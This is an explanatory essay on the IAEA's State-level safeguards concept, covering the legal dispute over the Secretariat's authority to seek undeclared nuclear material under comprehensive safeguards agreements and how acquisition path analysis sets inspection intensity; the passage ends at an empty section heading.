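# The IAEA's State-level safeguards concept and the dispute over the Secretariat's power to interpret its mandate

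## Who writes nuclear inspection rules and who applies them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, checks that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Its inspections and the bookkeeping behind them are called safeguards, and each state accepts them in an agreement with the agency. From the early 2000s the agency's Director General and staff, together called the Secretariat, developed a way of planning safeguards for a state as a whole instead of facility by facility. They have called it the State-level concept since 2004. In 2012 Russia and several other member states objected that it gave inspectors wider discretion that members had never approved. The Secretariat replied at length in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that the concept would create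 no new right or obligation, "nor any modification in the interpretation of existing rights and obligations". Noah Mayhew, in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020), found that member states were still arguing about it.

The dispute was over who may decide what the existing safeguards agreements allow, since the Secretariat had not changed their text. Understanding the dispute requires knowing who writes the agreements.

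### The Board, the General Conference and the Secretariat

The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, has been in force since 1957. Article III.A.5 authorizes the agency to "establish and administer safeguards". Article III.D requires it to carry out its activities with due observance of states' sovereign rights, subject to the Statute and to its agreements with those states. Inspectors therefore ordinarily have no general power of entry, and their access in a country depends on the agreements it has signed.

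The Board of Governors and the General Conference are the IAEA's policy-making organs. Article VI.F authorizes the Board, a body of 35 member states, to carry out the agency's functions, subject to the Board's responsibilities to the General Conference. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year, requests reports from the Director General and elects part of the Board. In 2025 it elected eleven states to the Board for two-year terms, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. Russia had a seat on the Board for 2025–2026.

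The Board approves the text of each safeguards agreement, then authorises the Director General to conclude it with the state and to implement it. In the year to June 2025, for example, the Board approved agreements for Equatorial Guinea and Somalia, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The Secretariat then decides which inspections to carry out, evaluates the results and reports a conclusion to the Board every year. Its internal plan for a particular state, called the State-level approach, does not need a Board vote. Several layers of managers and a departmental committee review the plan, and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it.

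This arrangement resembles a parliament that passes laws and a ministry that administers them, except that the states that approve the rules are also the states that inspectors visit. A government on the Board may want strict inspection of a neighbour and light inspection of itself, and it will consider both when it judges any discretion given to the Secretariat.

### Three kinds of agreement

The earliest agreements were item-specific. Mayhew explains that a supplier of nuclear equipment or fuel would usually insist on safeguards as a condition of the sale, and that the resulting agreement covered only the material, equipment and facilities it listed.

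The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, introduced a much wider standard. Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. These parties do so through comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs), which follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but they have concluded voluntary offer agreements. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, the agency may apply safeguards under these agreements to civilian material in select facilities.

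| Agreement | What it covers | States, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (CSA) | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | 183 |
| Item-specific | Listed material, equipment and facilities | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) |
| Voluntary offer | Nuclear material in selected facilities | 5 (China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States) |

The Secretariat counted 191 states in total on 30 June 2025, and subtracting the other eight leaves 183. Guinea and Somalia have since brought CSAs into force, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June 2026.

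Russia, in the bottom row, has a voluntary offer agreement, which matters for understanding the dispute. Under a CSA, the Secretariat tries to detect undeclared nuclear material anywhere in the state, while under a voluntary offer agreement it only tries to detect whether material has left safeguards at a selected facility in a way the agreement does not permit. Only ten facilities were selected in 2024 across all five nuclear-weapon states, according to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). The Secretariat said the State-level concept would apply to these states too, but in 2014 all 53 of the tailor-made plans in use were for states with CSAs.

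Russia was therefore objecting mostly to a method that inspectors would use on other countries, so its objection is hard to dismiss as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Russia also had little to lose, at least as an inspected state, if inspections elsewhere became more rigid. Neither point shows whether the objection was right.

### The additional protocol and the smaller instruments

An additional protocol (AP) is an agreement that a state may conclude in addition to its safeguards agreement. The Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a CSA in force. An AP gives inspectors more information about the state's entire nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from uranium ore to spent fuel), access to more places, and simpler administrative procedures. It expands the inspectors' means of checking the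 underlying agreement without changing that agreement's scope.

The origin of the AP bears directly on the later dispute because the Secretariat itself distinguished between using the authority it had and asking for more, and the Board had a say in both. When the Secretariat drew up its reforms in the 1990s, it divided them into two groups. The first contained measures it believed it could take under existing CSAs, and the Board approved these measures in June 1995. The second contained measures for which, in the words Mayhew quotes, "complementary authority" would help, and these became the model AP.

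States remain free to refuse an additional protocol (AP). By mid-2025, 144 states had one in force, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements (CSAs), while 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The 2014 IAEA document states in a footnote that the State-level concept is not a way to obtain from a state without an AP the information and access that only an AP provides. A state with both a CSA and an AP can receive the broader conclusion, the annual finding that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the EU's statement, 75 such states received it for 2025, and evaluations were still going on for another 63.

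States with little or no nuclear material may attach a small quantities protocol to their CSA, which suspends many of the CSA's procedures. The original standard text suspended both the state's duty to send the agency an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify anything there. In 2005 the Board adopted a revised text with fewer exemptions. Because the Board could not change a signed protocol without the other signatory's agreement, it authorised the Director General to exchange letters with each state to put the new text into effect. In June 2025, 86 states had the revised text and 13 still had the original. The number with the original fell to 11 by the end of the year, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement.

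Below all of these are the subsidiary arrangements, in which the Secretariat and the state work out how to apply the agreement in practice, including at each facility. They are technical, but they matter because the Secretariat holds that the agreement and the arrangements together give it room to adjust inspections.

### What happens in a routine inspection

Under a CSA, the state keeps a national system of accounting for nuclear material and declares to the agency what material it has, where it is kept, and what enters and leaves each facility. Inspectors then go to the facility, compare the declaration with the operator's records, and count, weigh, measure or sample the material at agreed points. The Secretariat still treats this process, called material accountancy, as the core of safeguards.

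The arithmetic is that of a warehouse audit. For a given area and period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg, and ends with a measured 407 kg. According to its records, it should have 410 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. If the measurements are accurate to one per cent, the error on 410 kg is about 4 kg, so the missing 3 kg could be measurement error rather than theft.

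Whether 3 kg is a concern depends on how much plutonium a bomb takes. The agency uses a measure called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, which at 60 per cent enrichment means about 42 kg of uranium. The figures allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, so they are not critical masses. The Secretariat used this unit in its early findings, reporting for 1976 that none of the 40 states it had inspected had diverted a significant quantity of safeguarded material.

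Accountancy alone is not enough. At a plant with a tonne of plutonium on its books, the same one per cent error amounts to 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. If a container's seal is intact, they can rely on the last measurement of its contents, and cameras cover the weeks when no inspector is present. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

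At the end of the year the Secretariat combines all this with whatever else it knows about the state, follows up discrepancies, and draws its conclusion. It offers credible assurance and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. Throughout the process, it must judge how often to visit, how many items to measure, which discrepancies to pursue, and how much evidence is enough. No agreement could settle all of these questions in advance, and a Board of 35 governments could not decide them case by case.

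### Reinterpretation and its neighbours

An inspector reinterprets its rules when it changes its view of what they require or permit while their text stays the same. Three other kinds of change are easy to confuse with reinterpretation.

Amending a safeguards agreement changes its text and requires the state's consent. In the year to June 2025, Cyprus, Mongolia and Oman amended theirs by replacing the old small quantities protocol with the revised one. Concluding a new agreement also requires consent, but it adds a second text and leaves the first unchanged. The standard example is an additional protocol. Changing a working method alters neither the text nor how anyone interprets it. In the same year, the IAEA notes, the Secretariat approved a procedure under which safeguards equipment at the United Arab Emirates' light-water reactors routinely sends data over a remote link. Inspectors were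 already entitled to collect these data, and the procedure changed only how they receive them.

Reinterpretation, unlike amendment or a new agreement, does not require the state's consent, which is why it appeals to inspectors and why governments watch for it. It is not improper in itself, since anyone who applies a general rule to a new case has to decide what the rule means. Nor does it always enlarge the inspector's powers. For 2023 the Secretariat drew conclusions even for states with the original small quantities protocol. For 2024, according to JAEA's table, it declined to draw one for 15 of them, although neither their protocols nor the agency's rights there had changed. The Secretariat cited the limits of the old text and the long time since the Board's 2005 decision. This looks more like a new view of what a conclusion requires than a stricter working standard, and it led the agency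 to claim less than before.

The dispute centers on the line between changing working methods and interpreting the agreement. The IAEA said in 2014 that a State-level approach might adjust the frequency and intensity of existing measures, always "within the flexibility provided for in the safeguards agreement and subsidiary arrangements". This describes a change of method, but how much flexibility an agreement provides is a question of interpretation, and the Secretariat was answering it on its own authority. Its assurance that no interpretation had changed is evidence of how it understood its own conduct. A government that read the agreement more narrowly could accept every fact in the Secretariat's account and still conclude that the rules had changed.

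## Whether inspectors may look for undeclared material

The dispute over the State-level concept rested on an older one about whether inspectors may look for material that a state has left out of its declaration. Planning safeguards for a whole state makes sense only if a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) allows this. Safeguards officials distinguish between the correctness of a declaration, meaning that what it lists is accurate, and its completeness, meaning that it lists everything it should. Everyone accepts that inspectors may check correctness, but governments and lawyers have argued since 1991 about whether they may also check completeness.

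### Two decades of checking declarations

From the early 1970s to 1991, inspectors working under CSAs checked declared material at declared facilities. The one regular exception was at research reactors, where they also looked for signs that the operator was irradiating undeclared material. Mayhew traces the wording of the annual safeguards statement, in which the Secretariat reported year after year that it had detected no diversion of "safeguarded nuclear material", which meant only material that states had declared. The statement for 1990, when Iraq was one of the states under inspection, followed the same formula.

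After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did, and they uncovered a large weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, describes the research centre at Al Tuwaitha. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory there. In other buildings on the site, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, and run enrichment equipment. Bigger plants stood at undeclared sites around the country. Mayhew cites an estimate that the programme, left alone, could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993.

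Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but it also did a good deal that the agreement allowed. It made more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate at Al Qaim, and INFCIRC/153, the model text for CSAs, did not require a state to report such production until the uranium was pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. Iraq did not have to announce a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so several large facilities could approach completion unreported. Workshops that made centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to report them. At least one government had suspicions about the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed them up without much stronger evidence.

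In its statement for 1991, the Secretariat conceded that violations "could occur without detection by the Agency". It attributed this to limits on its information and to "existing safeguards practices". The legal question became whether only the practices had failed in Iraq or the agreements had failed as well.

### A broad duty and narrow procedures

Part I of INFCIRC/153 contains the general undertakings, and Part II, from paragraph 26 onwards, sets out the procedures for carrying them out. Paragraph 2, in Part I, gives the agency "the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to "all source or special fissionable material" (in practice, uranium, plutonium and thorium) in the state's peaceful nuclear activities. The phrase does not include the word "declared". But the paragraph also requires the agency to act "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", and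 it limits the purpose of safeguards to verifying that material is not diverted to nuclear explosives.

The procedures in Part II are much narrower. On a routine inspection, the inspector may go only to strategic points, which are places inside declared facilities that the agency and the state have agreed on in advance. To go further, the agency must ask for a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77, which it may do when it considers its information "not adequate for it to fulfill its responsibilities". The state normally has to agree. If the Board of Governors decides that access is essential and urgent, the state must give it without delay, and the Board can report a refusal to the Security Council. Before 1993, the agency had rarely used this procedure. Rosenthal and colleagues count one special inspection, which Romania had requested, while Mayhew counts three, all at declared locations.

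Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist whom Mayhew interviewed, attributes the mismatch to the drafters' having taken Part II's approach from the older item-specific system, under which an inspector dealt with one facility at a time and drew a conclusion about it. In his view, Part I already contained what the agency needed to evaluate a state as a whole, but Part II gave it no procedures for doing so, and member states therefore had to negotiate the additional protocol (AP). He has compared the right to check completeness to a "sleeping genie" that Iraq woke up. His emphasis on how little Part II provides is sometimes useful to critics of the Secretariat, but he does not deny that the right exists.

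The drafting history supports the broad reading more than the narrow one. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated INFCIRC/153 between June 1970 and March 1971. Laura Rockwood reports in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that South Africa, which later built six nuclear weapons, proposed during the talks that inspection be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned", and that the drafters considered this and explicitly rejected it. It is therefore hard to argue that INFCIRC/153 implicitly contains the same limit.

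Her source for the episode is a 1984 review of the negotiations. The US government classified it as confidential and released it only in 1996, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Daniel Joyner, a professor of international law and the most persistent critic of the broad reading, complained in Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) that the review contains very little about what states other than the United States thought. That is a fair objection to using it as proof of a common intention, but the proposal was still made and rejected.

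The rejection also does not show how the drafters expected inspectors to find unreported material. David Fischer, who wrote the IAEA's official history, recorded that the delegations from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, successfully fought to confine routine access to strategic points. They accepted that special inspections would have no such limit once the Board had judged them necessary and the state had agreed. If Fischer is right, the 1971 compromise strictly limited routine inspections but allowed broad access in suspicious cases through an awkward procedure.

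### What the Board decided between 1991 and 1995

The first demand for completeness came from African governments. In September 1991 South Africa had just accepted a CSA after years of running enrichment plants outside safeguards, and its neighbours wanted to know whether it was declaring all the material those plants had produced. On their initiative the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of its inventory. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They investigated a test shaft hidden under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert and an abandoned nuclear facility just outside a security fence. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had made and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The case was an excellent demonstration that inspectors could assess completeness, but it is weaker as a legal precedent because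 South Africa's full cooperation meant that nobody tested how much access it was obliged to give.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed, for CSAs in general, the agency's right to carry out special inspections and "to ensure that all nuclear materials in peaceful activities are under safeguards". It expected special inspections "only on rare occasions". The decision took the form of a chairman's summary, a statement of the outcome that the chair reads out and members accept without a vote. Pakistan reminded the meeting that safeguards agreements were voluntary and that any change would have to be made with each state individually.

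The Romanian case, in June 1992, is a weaker precedent. A new government had told the agency about its predecessor's violations, and the Board, again through a chairman's summary, took note of the Director General's report and asked him to pass it to the Security Council for information. The decision treated past concealment as a breach of the agreement, but Romania had volunteered the evidence, and no one had an interest in contesting the agency's authority.

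North Korea did contest it. In 1992 it declared separating less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single run at its reprocessing plant, but the agency's analysis of samples from the plant pointed to several runs. US satellite images then showed two structures nearby that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste, which would have shown how much plutonium the plant had produced. North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. Hans Blix, the Director General, formally requested a special inspection, and in February 1993 the Board passed a resolution calling for checks on both the correctness and the completeness of the country's opening inventory. When North Korea still refused and threatened to leave the NPT, the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Board thus applied the broad reading to a state that resisted, using a procedure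 set out in the agreement.

Rockwood relies on all four decisions. She also records two objections that a few states have raised. One is that the decisions concerned particular countries, to which she replies that all CSAs are identical in substance. The other is that a chairman's summary is not a formal decision, to which she replies that the Board used one for one of its findings of non-compliance against Iraq, which nobody regards as informal. Her answer on form is convincing, but the objection about particular countries is stronger than she allows. South Africa and North Korea were both newcomers submitting their first inventories, and checking that a first inventory is complete is an obvious thing to do. Asking the same question of a state that has been under safeguards for twenty years is a further step, even if the text is the same.

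The Board took that step, at least as a matter of aims, in March 1995, when it endorsed a safeguards system designed to verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations under CSAs in general. In a footnote to his reports on Iran, the Director General has since relied on Board records for the position that paragraph 2 "authorizes and requires" the agency to seek to verify both. Joyner criticizes that footnote in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013). But the chairman's summary of March 1995 also recorded that the Board was not yet deciding on any specific measure or on its legal basis.

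### How Programme 93+2 divided the measures

That argument was part of Programme 93+2, which the Secretariat set up at the end of 1993 to work out, within two years, how to strengthen safeguards and what the legal, technical and financial consequences would be. The second volume of the *Review*, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), traces the legal questions through the Board's records.

In February 1995 the Secretariat presented the Board with two ways of reading the agreements. Under the first, the agency has a duty to verify the absence of undeclared material, so the agreements must be read as allowing it to perform that duty. Under the second, restrictive reading, the agency may well have that duty but can use a particular power only if the agreement explicitly grants it. The Secretariat was asking the Board about the agency's powers, since both readings left room for the duty.

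Egypt preferred the restrictive approach. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures going beyond the agreements would need an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state. Spain suggested instead that the Board or the General Conference could adopt an interpretative declaration, since the proposals served the purpose for which states had written INFCIRC/153. The Secretariat declined the larger role that Spain was offering it. It replied that the Board could choose to read the model text liberally, but that the agency could not interpret the agreements alone because they were bilateral, and that the Secretariat should not read more authority into them than they clearly implied.

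In May 1995 it sorted its proposals accordingly:

| | Existing authority (Part 1) | New authority needed (Part 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Evaluating everything known about a state together instead of facility by facility | Declarations about mines, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of certain equipment |
| Access | Environmental sampling, which picks up traces of nuclear work, where inspectors could already go | Entry to other buildings on a nuclear site and to certain places elsewhere |

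The division was roughly between what the agency could do with information and access it already had and what it would have to demand from a state. The Part 2 measures became the Model Additional Protocol. The United States welcomed the arrangement because it avoided a debate about the exact limits of the existing powers, and Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that most governments shared this view. They were willing to assume that new authority was necessary because the alternative was a long dispute that might settle nothing.

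This was sensible diplomacy, but it left room for a later dispute. A government that had gone along with the AP could say it had always understood checks for undeclared material to depend on it, while the Secretariat could say the AP had only provided better tools for an existing task. The 1995 records support the Secretariat on evaluation, which it had placed in Part 1, and the critics on access, which it had mostly placed in Part 2.

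### Rockwood and Joyner

The fullest exchange took place in 2014, while the Board was waiting for the Secretariat's second report on the State-level concept. Rockwood had worked in the IAEA's Office of Legal Affairs from 1985 until 2013 and was responsible for interpreting safeguards agreements, so she was defending a position she had helped develop. She argues that paragraph 2 makes the agency responsible for all material, that the drafters refused to limit that responsibility to reported material, and that the Board confirmed this before anyone had proposed an Additional Protocol.

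Several states had asked why the agency needed another agreement if it already had this authority. Rockwood answers that the CSA provides the right and the duty but only limited tools, such as special inspections, while the AP gives inspectors wider routine access. In *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, Rockwood (2018) points out that the Secretariat makes the same distinction in its annual reports. Similarly, a tax office can have a duty to collect tax on all income and still need a new law before it can demand bank records.

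Joyner thinks the distinction is an illusion. In Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), he starts from the words "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement" and from Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires an interpreter to read a term in its context. The context of paragraph 2 is the rest of the agreement, which contains detailed procedures for checking declared material but, apart from special inspections, none for finding undeclared material. He infers that the agency's tools "equal its authority", because it would make no sense for the drafters to grant a large power in one paragraph and then provide procedures for only half of it. He also argues that Rockwood's reading would let inspectors demand entry anywhere, as often as they liked, which no state would have accepted, and would make the AP a reduction of the agency's powers.

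The last part of this argument disputes a claim that Rockwood never makes, that a CSA lets inspectors enter any building they choose. Her explanation of the AP depends on their not being able to. Christopher Ford, who debated Joyner in 2012, had already answered the same charge. Ford (2012), in *"All" materials means all materials*, read paragraph 2 literally, but in New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards* he protested that he had never claimed unlimited powers for the agency. He wrote that the agreement makes the agency responsible for checking completeness without giving it adequate means, and that states wrote the AP to fix this.

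Joyner also accepts that the agency can pursue "any question" of improperly undeclared material through a special inspection, which is a larger concession than he seems to notice. The agency may request a special inspection only when its information is inadequate for its responsibilities. If those responsibilities stopped at declared material, it is difficult to see why a suspicion about undeclared material would ever qualify. The two lawyers therefore agree that the agency may act on such a suspicion, but they still dispute whether it may look for grounds for suspicion and whether it may withhold a clean finding until it is satisfied.

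The reports on Iran show why that matters. The Director General wrote in 2012 that the agency could verify Iran's declared material but could not provide credible assurance that there was no undeclared material, since Iran was not cooperating as necessary, "including by not implementing its Additional Protocol". Joyner called this *ultra vires*, beyond the agency's legal powers, in Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012). But the agency had only told the Board what it did not know; it had not forced access to any site. An inspectorate that may not report the limits of its knowledge is not much use. Still, the complaint has some substance, because an Additional Protocol is voluntary and a government that declines one may reasonably resent a report that lists the refusal as a lack of cooperation.

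Some critics take a middle position, that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared material that happen to reach it but may not search for them. Rockwood calls this disingenuous and borrows Blix's joke about a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there, even though he doesn't believe he dropped it there. The joke shows that the rule would make for poor inspections, but states are free to agree to poor inspections. The better answer to these critics is that paragraph 2 contains no such restriction.

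### What practice can prove

If the text favours Rockwood, Joyner's best remaining argument is that for twenty years nobody behaved as if the agency had the job of looking for undeclared material. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter must take account of later practice in applying a treaty, but only practice that establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. In its 2018 conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice, the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, explained that conduct has this effect only when the parties have taken a position on interpretation through it. Conduct by only some of the parties carries less weight and is only a supplementary aid. Silence can amount to acceptance where the circumstances called for a reaction. The Commission was writing about treaties between states, while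 a CSA is between a state and an organisation, but the equivalent convention for treaties involving organisations, adopted in 1986 and not yet in force, contains the same rule.

The practice before 1991 supports Joyner only if it reflected a shared view of the law. Rockwood says that it did not, and that inspectors concentrated on declared material "as a practical rather than legal matter". Yet in the same article she describes a "then-conventional, ill-founded belief" that the agency's *legal authority* stopped at what states had declared. If that belief was conventional, the old practice was more than a habit. Joyner also has strong evidence from Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency's legal office from 1984 to 1993 and later became Director General. ElBaradei wrote that for decades members expected the IAEA only to verify what they had declared. But he also wrote, in a passage that Arms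 Control Law quotes, that the agency could "theoretically invoke the right to look for undeclared material" by means of a special inspection, which implies that he thought the right existed. On this evidence, governments had agreed to leave the power unused but had not agreed that the agency lacked it.

The same test applies to the Board's decisions, which do not meet it as easily as the Secretariat's footnotes suggest. Joyner argues that the Board has no power to interpret a bilateral treaty and cites the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, but that judgment supports him less than he implies. The Court refused to treat whaling resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreed interpretation, but it also said that resolutions adopted by consensus may be relevant to what a treaty means. The Board's decisions are therefore good evidence of how the agency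 reads a CSA, but the view of the other party, the individual state, has to be established separately. A government that joined the consensus in the early 1990s, or that signed its CSA after 1995 knowing how the agency read it, would find it hard to dispute that reading. A government with an agreement from the 1970s that objected at every opportunity would have a much better case.

Joyner also cites the *Review*, which concludes that the existence of the AP suggests, "politically, if not also legally", that the agency cannot apply the protocol's measures in a state without one. He reads this as clear support for his position, but the passage concerns only the protocol's measures, and Rockwood agrees that they require an AP. Rosenthal and colleagues contradict Joyner on the scope of the duty, writing in the first volume that the basic undertakings of INFCIRC/153 "cover both correctness and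 completeness".

Rockwood replied that it was the critics of 2012 to 2014 who were "reinterpreting and thereby eroding" the agency's authority. If they succeeded, she wrote, a state with only a CSA could stop the agency from investigating signs of undeclared material. Whether she is right depends on which earlier understanding is taken as the baseline. The critics were changing the meaning of an unchanged text as the Board understood it in 1995, but the Secretariat and the Board had already changed it from what most officials assumed in 1985, which is why Joyner calls her view revisionist. Neither side can settle the matter by showing that the other's interpretation is newer, because a newer interpretation may still be correct.

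It seems best to divide the burden of proof. Paragraph 2 covers all material, and the drafters refused to narrow it, so anyone who says that the agency's task ends with the declaration should have to show that the parties agreed to that limit. The fact that the agency did not look for undeclared material for twenty years does not show such an agreement. But when an inspector wants something from a state, such as a document or entry to a building, the agency should have to point to the provision that obliges the state to provide it, because the obligation can come only from the state's consent. The Secretariat took much the same approach in 1995, when it said it had a duty to look for undeclared material and asked for the powers to do so.

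Evaluating a state as a whole required no new consent, and the State-level concept grew out of such evaluations. But a duty to look for undeclared material leaves open where inspectors should look in a particular country and how much routine inspection they can give up in exchange. The Secretariat developed its own method for deciding both, which begins with a study of how the state could obtain material for a weapon.

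## How the State-level method sets the amount of inspection

Until the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors used the Safeguards Criteria, a set of lists that the Secretariat wrote in the late 1980s. The lists gave the inspection activities for each type of facility and nuclear material, and how often and how thoroughly to carry them out. Under the State-level method, the Secretariat first decides what it needs to be able to detect in a particular country, then works out which inspections would detect it.

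The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a country with one nuclear reactor and no other nuclear plant, which shows how the two approaches differ. Spent fuel, a reactor's used fuel, contains plutonium mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste. To use the plutonium in a weapon, the government would have to remove spent fuel from the reactor site and chemically separate the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant.

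### Inspection by fixed list

Under the criteria, how often inspectors visited depended on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a form suitable for a weapon. The Secretariat aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. In the country with one reactor, that meant checking the spent fuel about four times a year.

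How thoroughly inspectors checked depended on a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, according to the material and the purpose of the visit. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the reactor's storage pond holds 400 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) with 4 kg of plutonium in each. Two assemblies then contain 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If the operator has replaced two of them with dummies, and inspectors examine n assemblies at random and always recognise a dummy, then

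chance of finding at least one dummy = 1 − (400 − n)(399 − n) / (400 × 399).

The inspectors have to examine 43 assemblies for a 20 per cent chance of detection, 118 for 50 per cent and 274 for 90 per cent.

When the Secretariat wrote the criteria, it could not rule out that a state already had everything it needed to process diverted material, so it assumed that every state might. Even if the country with one reactor had no known reprocessing plant, its inspection schedule allowed for a hidden one that was ready to run.

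A CSA contains none of these intervals or percentages. Paragraph 6 of the model text requires the IAEA to concentrate on material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made". Paragraph 78 requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effectiveness, and paragraph 81 provides for adjusting them to factors such as the characteristics of the state's fuel cycle. The agreement also caps routine inspection, but the IAEA wrote in 2014 that for certain types of facility the cap was often much higher than it needed. The criteria were the Secretariat's way of choosing a level below the cap. The State-level method therefore replaced one use of the Secretariat's discretion with another, and a state stood to lose a predictable schedule.

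The Secretariat complained that the criteria had lost their purpose. Its analysts had derived the criteria by studying how a state might divert material from each type of facility, but they wrote down only the resulting activities, not what each one was meant to detect. According to the IAEA, staff then concentrated on completing the activities.

### From objectives to a path

The State-level method starts from three generic objectives that are the same for every state with a CSA: to detect diversion of declared material, to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The Secretariat chose the wording of these objectives, but the agreement fixes their scope, and the states know what they are. A government that shares Joyner's narrow reading of the agreement will already object to the third objective.

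The Department of Safeguards has a State evaluation group for every state with a safeguards agreement, and this group then works out what the objectives mean for that state. A country officer leads the group, and its members are staff with relevant expertise, for example in the kinds of nuclear plant the state operates. The group carries out an acquisition path analysis, which identifies every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon and divides each one into steps. The analysis does not judge whether the government wants a weapon or consider how the state would design or build one.

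In the country with one reactor, the main path has three steps. The operator removes spent fuel, a hidden plant separates the plutonium, and a hidden workshop turns it into metal. The group sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting the removal of spent fuel or detecting undeclared reprocessing. A country that also had a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor would have more paths. It could, for instance, take uranium from the conversion plant, make it into targets, irradiate them secretly in the research reactor and extract the plutonium.

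CSAs do not explain how to identify a path or estimate how long it would take, so much depends on the group's judgement. Bytchkov and Cooley, in *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a dialogue between Russian and American experts, reported that the Secretariat counted a path as technically plausible if the state could complete it in five years or less. They were concerned that the result depended on what each group believed about the state's technical capabilities and how long it would need to develop a missing one. If one group thought that a hidden reprocessing plant would take four years and another, assessing a very similar country, thought six, only the first would count the path as plausible.

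The Secretariat was already adding to its internal guidance to make the work more consistent, according to *Implementation of Safeguards at the State level* (Aparo and Renis, 2019). *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches* (Renis and Aparo) described efforts to make the processes more uniform and avoid discrimination between states. A project on consistency ran from 2019 to 2023 and led to a revised internal procedure, which the department finalised in 2024. The procedure applies to states with the broader conclusion.

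Groups now compare each country with a model undeclared facility. The model includes standard times for processing a significant quantity and specifies the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a plant. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped define the model. The procedure also gives groups a basis for estimating how long it would take to misuse a declared facility, and new software for applying the method consistently.

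The result is a path length in one of three categories:

- near term: two years or less;
- medium term: between two and five years;
- long term: five years or more.

Because there is a category for long paths, a high estimate now seems to lower a path's priority instead of removing it from consideration. Suppose the country with one reactor has no experience of reprocessing and would need three years to build a hidden plant and separate 8 kg of plutonium. Its path is medium term. If it had laboratories with hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material, the group might estimate 18 months and call the path near term, even though the reactor and its fuel would be the same.

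The IAEA reported in 2025 that the procedure had produced "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results". If that is right, it answers much of Bytchkov and Cooley's concern about individual judgement. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. If the model facility takes too long to build, the department will overestimate path lengths everywhere. The state would struggle to notice this because it does not receive the analysis, though it may learn something from the Secretariat's questions and from the parts of the plan that officials discuss with it.

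### From path length to inspection targets

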